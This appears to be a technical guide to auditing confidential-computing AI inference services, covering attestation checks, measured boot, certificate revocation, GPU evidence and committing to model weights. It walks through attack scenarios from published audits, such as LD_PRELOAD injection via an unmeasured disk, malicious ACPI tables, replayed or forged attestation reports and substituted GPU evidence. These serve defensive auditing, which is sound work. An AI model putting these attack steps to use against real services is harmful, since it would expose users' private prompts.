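The provider calculates the root hash when it builds the image and puts it on the kernel command line. The measurement covers the command line, through the table of hashes on AMD and usually through RTMR2 on Intel. At boot, the ramdisk, which is also measured, reads the root hash from the command line and uses it to set up dm-verity. The kernel then rejects any disk blocks the host has altered, and if the host changes the root hash to match an altered disk, the measurement changes.

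Lit Protocol runs its service on dstack in an AMD CVM. Its client recomputes the launch measurement from the firmware, kernel, ramdisk and command line that the machine declares. The command line contains the hash of the file system, so the measurement identifies one operating-system image. A match shows only that the machine declared its files truthfully. Lit Protocol separately checks whether the files are approved, using a public list of permitted images.

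This protection works for read-only disks. Tinfoil's image keeps temporary data in memory, but customers can attach an encrypted disk whose data survives a restart, and the measurement doesn't cover that disk. Encryption and integrity checks prevent the host from reading or forging the disk's contents, but Tinfoil says they don't stop it from restoring an older copy. If a program keeps its list of blocked keys on such a disk, the host could unblock a key by restoring a copy made before the key was blocked.

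### Configuration files and container lists

Providers want to change the list of containers without building a new operating system, so they usually keep it in a separate file and add the file's hash to the measurements separately. Tinfoil's configuration file names the containers, the CVM version and the model. Tinfoil puts the file's SHA-256 hash on the kernel command line, and the boot process checks the file on disk against that hash. On Intel hardware, dstack records the hash of its configuration as an event in RTMR3. Phala says that the CVM also checks each container's hash before downloading the container, which helps only if the file lists containers by hash.

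AMD's hardware has no run-time registers, so on AMD machines dstack uses HOST_DATA, a 32-byte field that the host fills in at launch and that AMD includes in the signed report. In Lit Protocol's service, this field holds the hash of a document that names the application, the configuration hash and the key service. Intel has a similar fixed field for configuration data, MRCONFIGID, and Phala explains how to check it with a single comparison, without replaying a log.

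The host chooses the value of both fields, and AMD's firmware doesn't interpret HOST_DATA. A dishonest host could enter the hash of the approved configuration and give the machine a different configuration. HOST_DATA is therefore useful only if software in the measured image hashes the configuration it received, compares the result with HOST_DATA, and stops if they differ. The auditor has to find that comparison in the source code.

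Exactly what goes into a hash is also worth checking. Hess and colleagues looked at how Meta hashed folders of model weights and prompts for WhatsApp's service. Meta's program hashed each file's contents, sorted the results by file name, and hashed the sequence, but it left out the names. Suppose a folder holds one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. An insider could rename the first file to something the service ignores and give the second file the first one's original name. If the contents still sort in the same order, the hash doesn't change, but the service now uses the prompt for short conversations on long ones. An insider could replace the model weights with a spurious file in the same way. Hess and colleagues rated the problem as low severity and recommended hashing a packaged archive, which includes the names. Meta had not changed the method when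 they reviewed the fixes, and argued that these folders can't introduce code that the measurement doesn't cover.

### Two inputs that WhatsApp's measurement missed

The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing documents two cases in which the host could change an input while the attestation stayed valid. Hess and colleagues rated both high severity.

The first, TOB-WAPI-13, is the LD_PRELOAD problem. The host gave each CVM a virtual disk containing settings, certificates and proofs from the public log, and no measurement covered this disk. At startup, the CVM copied specific files from the disk into its own file system. One of these files contained environment variables (named settings that Linux passes to a program) for a service that set up connections for monitoring data.

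An insider with access to the host could add an LD_PRELOAD line to that file, but would also have to get the library it named into the machine. The list of files to copy allowed anything in the folder of log proofs whose name ended in ".json", and the copying script didn't check the contents, so the insider could name the library "evil.json". The monitoring service, which started before the main server and ran with full privileges, would load the library. The library would then replace the main server with a copy that sent user data out through the logs. A client checking the attestation would still see the approved measurement.

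Meta kept the file outside the measurement and restricted what could be in it. The CVM now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes aren't allowed, even a permitted variable can no longer point to a library in another folder. Meta also replaced the ".json" pattern with exact file names.

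TOB-WAPI-17 concerned ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs while detecting devices. In WhatsApp's service, QEMU supplied the tables from the host. They weren't part of the memory that the host loads at launch, so AMD's launch measurement didn't include them.

Hess and colleagues created a table describing a nonexistent device whose start-up routine wrote the value DEADBEEF to a chosen memory address. They compiled the table with Intel's standard tool, passed it to QEMU through an ordinary option, and started a virtual machine. When they read that address from inside the machine, it contained DEADBEEF. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the CVM's own kernel runs the routine and has access to the decrypted memory. A real attacker could use such a table to read and change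 memory, or to locate the kernel in preparation for another attack.

Meta replaced the bootloader with one built on Stage0, from the open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the ACPI table, and the bootloader checks the table it receives from QEMU against that hash. The hash therefore also appears in Meta's public log, and Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish the table itself and the QEMU command that generates it. Trail of Bits later wrote that any tampering would now change the measurement. According to the more detailed account in the audit, a host that swaps the table should instead fail the bootloader's check.

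On Intel hardware, ACPI tables should be measured into RTMR0, so a forged table should change that register's value. The client will detect the change only if it compares RTMR0 with a computed value. A provider might leave RTMR0 out because its value varies with the size of the machine, but that would again let a forged table go undetected. Intel tells operating systems to treat ACPI data as untrusted, since the firmware can measure a table but can't determine whether it is safe.

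Meta measured the hardware tables and validated the variables. Either remedy is acceptable under Trail of Bits' rule that anything a TEE loads must be included in the measured boot or treated as potentially hostile.

### Listing and marking what the host supplies

An auditor can look for similar gaps in any service by listing everything the host supplies and marking each item as measured, validated or trusted without a check.

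1. Get the command that starts the virtual machine. Every disk, table, device and setting in it is an input. If the provider won't show the command, note that as a limit of the audit.
2. Search the image for places where it takes in data: disks it mounts, files it copies, variables it reads, and devices it talks to. QEMU has a configuration device, fw_cfg, through which firmware can ask the host for data. Intel gives sixteen examples, including the memory map, the boot order and certificates for secure web connections, and requires TDX firmware to measure whatever it takes this way.
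3. Search the kernel's drivers too. Hess and colleagues recommend smatch, a program that analyses source code and can list each place where a driver reads a value from the host. In WhatsApp's kernel it turned up a driver for a type of network switch that the CVM had no apparent reason to support. An unneeded driver is best removed.
4. Test which inputs the measurement covers. Change one, recompute the expected value, and see whether it differs. For AMD, the options of VirTEE's tool are a convenient guide, because the tool calculates the launch measurement from those options alone.
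5. For each input that isn't measured, read the code that validates it, then feed it a bad value. Hess and colleagues altered a file that WhatsApp's CVM was supposed to check against the public log. The checking service reported an error and failed, and the main server started anyway. Meta has since made the server's start depend on the check.
6. Mark whatever remains as trusted blindly and work out the worst value that the host could supply.

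The table applies the marks to inputs from the systems described so far.

| Input from the host | How the CVM treats it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, ramdisk and command line on AMD, with QEMU's table of hashes | The firmware compares each with a measured hash | Measured |
| The firmware's saved settings on AMD | QEMU warns that the measurement leaves them out | Trusted blindly, unless the firmware keeps no saved settings |
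| List of processor features on AMD | The security processor checks values in two ranges | Partly validated |
| WhatsApp's ACPI tables before the fix | The kernel ran any routine in them | Trusted blindly |
| WhatsApp's ACPI tables after the fix | The bootloader compares them with a measured hash | Measured |
| WhatsApp's environment variables after the fix | The CVM accepts fixed names and harmless characters | Validated |
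| The login key on RedPill's development image | A script installed whatever the operator supplied | Trusted blindly |
| Tinfoil's optional persistent disk | The CVM detects forged contents but accepts an older copy | Partly validated |

An input that a CVM trusts without checking doesn't always cause a leak. The disk that WhatsApp's host supplied also contained clock settings and AMD's certificates for the chip. The host can't forge the certificates because AMD has signed them. An auditor would have to find out whether the host could set the wrong time, and whether the CVM would then accept an expired certificate.

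## Fresh attestation: checking the processor's signed report

Once an auditor knows which measurement an honest machine would report, they get a report from the running service and check whether a genuine processor with patched firmware has just signed it. The user's software must repeat this check before it trusts a key, so it's worth going through the steps by hand once and then reading the client's code to see which of them it performs.

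### The check in eight steps

1. Send a nonce. The client generates a random value and asks for a report that includes it. Phala's *Attestation* gives the commands for Phala's gateway, with a nonce of 32 random bytes, so anyone with an API key can try it. If the server picks the value instead, it can pick one from an old report.
2. Receive the report and the certificates that come with it. Everything in this delivery comes from the party under test. A client that sends the prompt in the same message as the request finds out about a failed check too late.
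3. Verify the report's signature and each certificate above it, up to a root certificate that the client already holds. If the client skips this, anyone can type the right measurement into a file and call it a report. Accepting a root certificate from the server is just as bad, because an attacker can create one.
4. Check that the chip maker hasn't revoked any of the certificates. Otherwise an attacker can sign reports with a key that the chip maker already knows to be stolen.
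5. Check the firmware's patch level. Otherwise an attacker can run old firmware with a published flaw and use the flaw to forge reports or extract keys.
6. Check that debug mode is off. If it is on, the host can start the approved image, report the approved measurement, and read the prompts out of memory.
7. Compare the measurement with the expected one. Without this comparison, a genuine processor running the operator's own software passes.
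8. Check that the report data contains the nonce, usually as part of a hash that also covers the CVM's public key. Otherwise the host can replay an old report. The client has to read the value inside the signed report. Phala's gateway also prints a copy next to the report, and an attacker can edit that copy.

No field in the report can be trusted until the signature has been verified. The order of the remaining checks matters little, since a single failure is reason enough to refuse the connection.

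### The certificate chains

AMD's processors sign reports with a versioned chip endorsement key, or VCEK. Each chip has a different VCEK for each patch level of its firmware. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes two certificates above it in the chain, those of the AMD SEV Key (ASK) and the AMD Root Key (ARK). Each product family has its own pair, except that Siena processors use Genoa's. A client that has only one family's root will reject genuine machines from another. The fix is to add the missing root to the client after checking it against AMD's copy.

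Some cloud companies use a different key, the VLEK, which AMD issues to them and they load into their machines. The VLEK has its own intermediate certificate under the same root. Hess and colleagues advised Meta against using the VLEK, because one compromised security processor could leak it.

Intel's chain has an extra link. A small program called the quoting enclave, which runs in its own TEE on the same machine, signs the quote. The machine's provisioning certification key (PCK) certifies the quoting enclave, and one of two Intel certificate authorities certifies the PCK.

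| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the report | VCEK | Quoting enclave, backed by the PCK |
| Intermediate certificate | ASK | Processor CA or Platform CA |
| Root certificate | ARK, one per product family | Intel's root CA |
| Where an outsider gets the chip's certificate | AMD's Key Distribution Service, by chip identifier and patch level | Usually inside the quote |
| Where an outsider gets the root | The same AMD service | Intel's certificate service, which also prints a fingerprint |
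| Revocation lists | One per product family, from the same AMD service | One for each intermediate authority, from Intel's service |

AMD's service is a public website, and the report contains the chip identifier and patch level needed for the request. Looking up a PCK certificate is harder for an outsider, because Intel requires either an encrypted identifier of the machine or a file that the machine produces. This rarely matters in an audit, since the quote normally includes the certificate, which the client can check against the root.

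The auditor should compare the root certificate built into the client with the chip maker's own copy. zkSecurity found that dcap-qvl, the open-source library that dstack uses to verify Intel quotes, stored Intel's root certificate as unexplained rows of numbers. Users had no documented way to tell whether those numbers were Intel's. Phala has since added comments giving their source.

The verifier also has to check that the quoting enclave matches the signed description Intel publishes of the genuine one. OSV's *CVE-2026-22696*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the dcap-qvl library downloaded this description but never verified Intel's signature on it or checked the quoting enclave against it. An attacker could substitute a description that approved a malicious quoting enclave, then use that enclave to sign any quote. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of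 10. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) credits the discovery to Rahul Saxena of the security company Bluethroat Labs, who reported it in January 2026. Version 0.3.9 of the library fixed the flaw, and Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Revocation

Anyone can download Intel's revocation lists. In June 2025 zkSecurity downloaded one with a single command and found certificates revoked for "Key Compromise". At that time dcap-qvl did not check the lists, although Intel's documentation includes doing so in the minimum checks on a quote. zkSecurity rated the gap as low severity, and Phala's developers added the check.

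Many installations fetch Intel's data through a caching server, which the service provider may run. Intel's signature on a list keeps the cache from deleting an entry, but a dishonest operator can keep serving an old list until it expires. The list that zkSecurity downloaded was due for replacement after 30 days, so a client that relied on such a cache could accept a key revoked on the second day for another four weeks. An auditor can rule this out by fetching the list directly from Intel.

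A clean result from the revocation list is weaker evidence on AMD hardware. Hess and colleagues report that VCEKs taken from compromised chips are freely available online, and that AMD still issues those chips certificates that are valid for seven years. It seems hard to revoke a single chip, because a revocation list identifies certificates by serial number and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero.

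A client can get around this by accepting only chips that the provider says it owns. WhatsApp's client had no such list when Hess and colleagues reviewed it, so anyone with a leaked key from any AMD chip could have impersonated Meta's machines. They rated this flaw, TOB-WAPI-10, as high severity. They also warned that a client must read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, since someone with a stolen key can sign a report with any identity in it. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, where outsiders can look for chips whose keys have leaked. Hess and colleagues consider that a partial fix.

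### Patch levels, and the report that vouched for itself

AMD expresses the patch level as four numbers, one each for the security processor's bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Its newer Turin chips have a fifth number. The client needs a minimum for each number, because one outdated component can be enough to allow an attack.

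The firmware writes the patch-level numbers into the report, and AMD writes them into the VCEK certificate. WhatsApp's client enforced a minimum but read the numbers from the report. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw, TOB-WAPI-8, as high severity. Firmware at a given patch level can derive the VCEK for that level and lower ones, but not for higher ones. Compromised old firmware can therefore write any number into the report, but it can't produce a signature that verifies against the certificate for a newer version.

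In their scenario, a Meta engineer gets hold of an AMD chip with an old bootloader. A flaw AMD disclosed in 2021 lets the engineer load malicious firmware onto the chip's security processor. The firmware then issues a report with the genuine WhatsApp measurement, the latest recommended patch levels, and the engineer's own public key in the report data. WhatsApp's software never has to run on this chip. The engineer takes the report into Meta's network, puts a machine between the users and the real service, and presents the report with the chip's certificate for the old patch level. The signature is valid and the patch level looks current, so the client connects.

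Meta's fix was to read the patch levels from the certificate. A client gets much the same protection if it fetches the certificate for the patch level stated in the report directly from AMD, because the forged signature won't verify against the key in that certificate. WhatsApp's client had instead accepted the certificate the server sent.

The new minimum firmware versions are in the source code of the WhatsApp client, according to Trail of Bits. When AMD fixes another flaw, users who haven't updated the app will presumably keep accepting the vulnerable firmware. An auditor should look up when the provider last raised the minimums and compare the date with AMD's security bulletins.

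Intel publishes patch information for each processor type, and the verifier turns it into a status such as UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked. Saxena found that dstack's verifier reported this status but never rejected a machine because of it, even when the status was Revoked. An application that checked only the verifier's overall "valid" flag would therefore have accepted a machine with a revoked status. Phala rated the problem as high severity, made the check mandatory by default and retired the flag. zkSecurity's 2025 audit covered a separate gap, in which the library ignored the lists of revoked certificates.

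Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* says that OutOfDate appears as a warning rather than a failure on its Intel machines, and may be acceptable depending on Intel's advisories. Accepting it is defensible, since a provider can't patch every server on the day a fix comes out. But someone has to read the advisories, which automatic client software won't do. The audit should state which statuses the client accepts and for how long. Even an UpToDate status doesn't prove that a quote is genuine, because *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a physical attack that produced a forged Intel quote with that status.

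### Debug mode and the settings around it

Debug mode is a single bit in AMD's policy field. Intel sets aside eight bits and tells verifiers to reject the machine if any of them is set. The dcap-qvl library used to test only one of them. Nobody could exploit the omission because the other seven had no function yet, but a later microcode update might have given them functions. The library now tests all eight.

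WhatsApp's client required debug mode to be off and rejected machines that could hand a CVM over to another host. Hess and colleagues listed other settings that the client didn't check. One forbids CXL devices, a kind of add-on memory that an attacker with physical access could use to tamper with the CVM's encrypted memory. Others hide the encrypted memory from the host or switch off power readings that can leak secrets. Hess and colleagues rated the omission as informational, the lowest grade. Meta answered that its kernel didn't support most of these settings yet and that it was working with vendors to add them. An auditor of a service in the same position should record the missing settings and check again after the next kernel upgrade.

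### WhatsApp's reports without a nonce

Phones running WhatsApp connect to the CVM over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. The CVM presents a certificate that contains an attestation report. The report data held a hash of the CVM's public key, which tied the key to the hardware. But the report contained nothing from the client, so the CVM, or anyone who had copied its private key, could use one report for any number of connections. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw, TOB-WAPI-7, as high severity.

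In their scenario, some Meta engineers have no physical access to the production machines. They buy an ordinary AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and attack its memory with a malicious CXL device until they have the private key. Nobody is watching this machine, so they can retry as often as they need. They then install a program on Meta's network, between users and the real service, and give it the key and its certificate. The program completes the secure connection with each phone, opens a second one to the genuine CVM, passes the messages along, and keeps a plain-text copy.

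By then, the attackers may have thrown away the processor they attacked. One successful attack in a private workshop gives them lasting access to a service's traffic without anyone touching the service's own machines.

Every TLS client sends a random number, the client_random, when it opens a connection, and Meta now includes this number in each report. An old report therefore no longer matches a new connection, and Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved.

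*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports that this same arrangement is vulnerable to a different attack. The attacker forwards the client's random number to a genuine machine, gets a report back, and passes it to the client. The report is new and correctly signed, but it comes from a machine other than the one the client is talking to. Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during the connection's setup, and all seven failed. The flaw has a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

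How hard this is for the attacker depends on what else the report data covers. If it also includes a hash of the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key and a genuine machine that is still using it. That is considerably harder than replaying a file, so Meta's change was worth making. Sardar recommends attesting after the connection is set up. Trail of Bits similarly advises developers to base the report on a value derived from the messages that set up the connection, because an attacker in the middle can't reproduce that value on the other side.

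### The client's nonce or a short-lived token

Cohere's product uses a different method on each kind of processor to get a fresh attestation. A customer-side program, which Cohere calls a proxy, fetches the service's encryption key and decides whether to trust it.

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key, and the report must contain that nonce. On Intel machines, the customer doesn't see the exchange. The Intel Trust Authority service sends its own nonce to the CVM, checks the quote, and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks the token's signature and expiry time.

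The same token can serve every customer who connects in those minutes, whereas a nonce requires a new report for each fetch. But with a token, the customer accepts evidence that may be a few minutes old and relies on a correct clock. A computer whose clock is an hour slow will accept a token that expired up to an hour ago.

Suppose an attacker copies a CVM's private encryption key at noon. Tokens last five minutes, and the latest one was issued at noon. Customers' software checks a key when it fetches it and then uses it for an hour. The five minutes stand in for Cohere's "few minutes", and the other figures are invented. The table shows when the attacker obtains the last prompt.

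| Freshness | The CVM shuts down at noon | The CVM keeps running and changes its key at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce from the client | 1:00 p.m. (60 minutes) | 1:00 a.m. (13 hours) |
| Five-minute token | 1:05 p.m. (65 minutes) | 1:05 a.m. (13 hours 5 minutes) |
| None | Up to seven years later | Up to seven years later |

If the CVM has shut down, nobody can answer a new nonce for its key. Only customers who fetched the key just before noon keep using it, until 1:00. With a token, the attacker can keep persuading new customers to accept the key until 12:05, and the last of them uses it until 1:05.

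AMD's certificate is valid for seven years, but its expiry isn't a firm limit on the attack, because AMD generates a new certificate on request. In practice, the attack ends when the client stops accepting the measurement or the patch level.

The right-hand column is less reassuring because, while the genuine CVM still uses the stolen key, it answers every nonce correctly and receives valid tokens. The attacker only has to watch the traffic and decrypt it. The choice between a nonce and a token makes a difference of five minutes here, while the key's lifetime accounts for half a day. Cohere says its CVMs rotate their keys. An auditor should ask how often they do so and how long the client keeps using a key before fetching another.

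Phala defends leaving a freshness value out of the TLS certificates that dstack issues. It argues that stealing the key requires breaking into a production CVM, and that the right response is then to revoke the measurement. This argument has some merit, since the table shows that a nonce does little against a thief while the victim keeps running with the same key. But revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, which in Hess and colleagues' scenario takes place on a processor that the provider has never seen. Revoking the measurement also shuts out every honest machine that runs the same image. A nonce would have stopped the attack in that scenario once the engineers' processor was switched off, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

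Phala's newer gateway accepts a nonce and provides a time after which its report counts as stale. According to Phala, the report data covers the nonce and the gateway's keys, so checking the time doesn't replace checking the nonce.

Neither method helps against an attacker who controls the signing. The malicious firmware in TOB-WAPI-8, or someone with a leaked VCEK, could put any client's nonce into a forged report within moments. Only the checks on patch level, revocation and chip identity guard against this.

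### Who should run the check

A user can verify the report with a program on their own machine, as Cohere's proxy does for AMD's CPU evidence. The only new party they have to trust is the program's developers. The user has to keep the program's roots, revocation lists and minimum patch levels up to date. They are also exposed to its bugs, which can be serious, as the history of dcap-qvl shows. Phala maintains that library and recommends it for local verification, so a user who runs it locally still isn't fully independent of the provider. zkSecurity recommended Intel's reference library as one alternative. An auditor can check the same quote with both libraries and investigate any disagreement.

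Users who don't want this upkeep can reasonably use a chip maker's verification service, but they then have to trust an online service, its staff and its signing key as well as the chip maker's hardware. Intel offers to prove that the programs that produced a given token ran unmodified inside Intel's own TEEs. This proof would expose a rogue operator at the service, but it still depends on Intel's hardware.

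A token also shows only that the evidence matched some policy. Cohere's policy for Intel machines is registered with Intel Trust Authority, and the token contains the policy's name and hash. A careless or dishonest provider could register a policy that accepts almost anything, and Intel would still correctly confirm the match. The client therefore has to compare the hash in the token with the hash of the policy that the auditor reviewed.

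The provider's own verdict is worth the least. Phala offers a public service that decodes and verifies quotes, which is useful for seeing what a quote contains, but a dishonest provider could make it approve anything. Cohere's app shows a green shield for each verified model, but Cohere acknowledges in its documentation that nothing links the display to the customer's actual connection.

An unrelated third party can usefully double-check a single quote. Relying on one for every connection is harder to justify, because the user would have to trust a company with no other role in the service, and an attacker who took over that company could approve fake machines for all its customers.

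The auditor should test the verifier with bad evidence as well as good, whoever runs it. Trail of Bits believes that such tests would have caught many of the problems in WhatsApp's service. With little equipment, the auditor can change one byte of a valid report, send yesterday's report in answer to today's nonce, raise the minimum patch level above the machine's own, or put the machine's certificate on a test revocation list. Under NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier should reject stale evidence, unexpected firmware and revoked certificates. The auditor should also watch the network during each test to make sure that the client sends no prompt after the check fails.

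## GPU evidence and model weights

A CVM can pass every check described so far and still send the prompt to a GPU whose memory the host can read. The GPU has to hold prompts, answers and weights unencrypted while it computes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a GPU runs in its ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read its memory over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's launch measurement also doesn't identify the model, because the CPU takes it before the CVM loads the weights from disk.

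### What the GPU signs

The identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each confidential GPU doesn't sign reports itself. When the GPU starts, it mixes a fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key certifies the result. Gu and colleagues traced the check that follows on an H100:

1. A verifier in the CVM collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a tampered driver could supply a false one.
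2. It verifies the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates.
3. It requests the report and verifies the signature. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.
4. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for them.
5. It compares the records with the reference values. One mismatch is a failure.

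An auditor can compute a CVM's expected measurement from source code, but can't do the same for most of the GPU's firmware because NVIDIA keeps it closed. A matching GPU measurement therefore shows only that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, and the audit should list that firmware among the things users have to trust. The records don't cover the model weights either.

Confidential mode is supposed to prevent the host from accessing the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's whole register space from the host. They found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publicly document what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those values matter.

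The verifier can be a program on the user's side or NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns its verdict as a signed token. The local program described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA, so it only removes the need to trust the online service's verdict. Using the service also reduces privacy slightly, because NVIDIA collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity with each request. A client that contacts the service directly therefore reveals which GPU is about to handle its prompt.

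Intel's attestation service can verify both the CPU and the GPUs (Intel, 2026). It checks the CPU quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's result in its own token. The token has an overall result for up to eight GPUs and separate entries for each, which include whether debugging is off and whether the measurements match. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the nonce match as agreement with the value given to the GPU when it made the report. That entry would be true even if the provider had chosen the nonce, so the client has to check that the nonce is the one it sent.

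### Two places to check the GPU

Prem, which sells confidential inference, gives the GPU evidence to its client software, which checks it and the CPU evidence on the user's machine before sending a request. Cohere's proxy does much the same on AMD machines, using NVIDIA's service to check the GPU evidence. Prem describes the GPU evidence as an optional part of its report, so an auditor should remove that evidence from a valid response and see whether the client refuses to continue.

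In Tinfoil's design, the CVM checks each GPU with NVIDIA's nvattest tool while booting, and stops if a check fails. The client verifies only the CPU report. If the measured code contains the GPU check and the machine is running, the GPUs passed. This is why the sample results in Phala's *Confidential Service Verifier Python SDK* list NVIDIA evidence for NEAR AI and RedPill but only Intel evidence for Tinfoil, so the lack of NVIDIA evidence isn't a fault in Tinfoil's service.

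| | Client receives the GPU evidence | Measured code checks the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | NVIDIA's result for the GPUs | The CPU report only |
| What the auditor reads | The client's checks, and the code that collects the evidence | The boot code and its copy of NVIDIA's tool |
| Time of the check | Whenever the client asks for new evidence | At boot |
| How it can fail | The client accepts missing, old or borrowed evidence | The boot code ignores a failure, or a GPU stays in use after NVIDIA revokes its certificate |

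The auditor should read the boot code closely in both designs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of Google's confidential GPU machines, notes that the CVM has to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before the GPU accepts work, and that this state doesn't appear in the attestation report. Software could make the switch without checking anything, so the auditor should confirm that the switch happens only after the check has succeeded.

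In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* found that the RedPill models hosted by the company Chutes exposed no NVIDIA result and no configuration hash, so an outsider could not check the GPU or establish that the CVM had checked it.

### Tying this GPU to this CVM

A genuine GPU report can come from a different computer than the one running the service. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stole an Intel signing key through a physical attack, which let them forge CPU reports. They then presented NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this substitution works because NVIDIA's reports aren't bound to a particular virtual machine.

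Prem makes the GPU's challenge depend on the CPU report, so GPU evidence made for an earlier report fails verification. However, a host could still forward the challenge to a confidential GPU in another machine and return that GPU's response.

Software in the CVM has to tie the GPU evidence to the GPU that receives the prompt. NVIDIA's driver negotiates a secret with the GPU, derives session keys from it, and uses them to encrypt the data it sends over PCIe. If the measured code checks the GPU it shares those keys with, and refuses to use any other, the prompt goes to a GPU that passed the check. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU report in their attack, so no such code was running. GPU evidence can't make up for a false CPU report, so a check inside the measured image seems better than only sending evidence to the client, though a service can do both.

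*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a separate field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field is optional, and its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". If a token shows that the CPU and GPU passed but omits this field, the auditor has to find the binding in the code. The draft was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

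Newer hardware should strengthen the link. With Trusted I/O, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and passes the evidence to the CVM, which can then give the GPU direct access to the CVM's private memory. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026, while NVIDIA's driver still relied on the older encrypted transfers.

### Several GPUs

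Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Chutes says that on the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), a provider can give a CVM either one GPU or all eight on the board in a mode called Protected PCIe. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs, but NVIDIA left traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, so someone able to tap the NVLink connections could read it. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic too, and Super Protocol (2026) lists protected configurations of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The auditor should therefore ask for the GPU generation and mode.

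The number of reports also matters because an overall result of "true" covers only the GPUs in the request. A provider could leave out an unprotected GPU or submit one good GPU's report eight times. Prem's client rejects duplicates and requires the set it receives to match the set in NVIDIA's signed result. The auditor still needs to know how many GPUs the machine should have. On Hopper boards, the switches between the GPUs need checking too, and NVIDIA's *Releases* includes a verifier for systems with eight GPUs and four switches.

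Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of GPUs stays fixed after start-up and that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. A model spread across eight GPUs violates the second assumption, so an auditor couldn't tell from a token in their format whether that arrangement is safe.

### A verifier that skipped the signatures

*Is private inference real yet?* reported in May 2026 that Phala's Python library private-ai-verifier decoded both companies' tokens with the setting `verify_signature=False`. The library therefore could not have distinguished a forged token with "true" in the right field from a real one.

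How easily an attacker could exploit this flaw depends on where the token comes from. If the library fetches it from NVIDIA over a secure web connection, the attacker has to break that connection, but a provider that supplies the token itself only has to edit some text. The registry acknowledges that its checks inherit the flaw, so its green ticks for GPU evidence provide less assurance than they appear to.

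The fix is small because NVIDIA and Intel both publish the keys for validating their tokens. It's unclear whether Phala has made it. Phala's documentation now directs users to a TypeScript verifier and a program called Private AI Proxy. Anyone still using the Python library can check for the fix by searching its source for that setting, then changing one value in a valid token and seeing whether the library accepts the altered token.

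### A commitment to the weights

Even perfect hardware evidence does not show which model is running, and test prompts cannot establish it either. Liu (2026) points out in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that a dishonest provider can route test prompts to the advertised model and other users' prompts to a substitute.

Tinfoil (2026) addresses this with modelwrap, an open-source tool that extends the measurement to the weights. It downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and checks the files against the published checksums. It then packs them into a read-only disk image and calculates a hash-tree root over the image. The root goes into Tinfoil's configuration file, whose hash is already on the measured command line:

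root = MerkleRoot(weights image)

c = SHA-256(configuration file containing root)

measurement = Measure(firmware, kernel, ramdisk, command line containing c)

Different weights give a different root, which changes c and therefore the measurement. The measured code uses dm-verity to check each block against the root as the model server reads it. Checking a publisher's signature once wouldn't be enough, because the host could alter the disk afterwards.

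The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image (1/128 + 1/128² + …), because each 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes. For a model of 140 gigabytes, the path from any block to the root passes through four blocks of hashes. Tinfoil measured loading times about 80% longer when nothing was already in memory, but no slowdown once the weights had reached the GPU.

An auditor can repeat the calculation for a public model by running modelwrap on the same version, comparing the root with the one in the configuration file, hashing that file, and recomputing the measurement. Tinfoil packed the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 in less than fourteen minutes, not counting the download.

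The commitment covers what the CVM reads from that disk. The auditor still has to confirm that the model server loads its weights only from there. The auditor should also read the server's start-up options, because a setting such as a short context window can make the right weights perform like a worse model.

### The wrong model on 5 May 2026

*Is private inference real yet?* records a live model substitution at NEAR AI. A user's software requested DeepSeek-V3.1, but Qwen3.5-122B, a different company's model, served the request. The Hermes client detected the substitution by comparing the served model's name with the requested one.

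The registry lists no cause. NEAR AI's error messages refer to model "aliases", so someone may have pointed a retired name at a newer model without meaning to deceive anyone. But the user chose one model and got another, and valid CPU and GPU evidence wouldn't have revealed the substitution.

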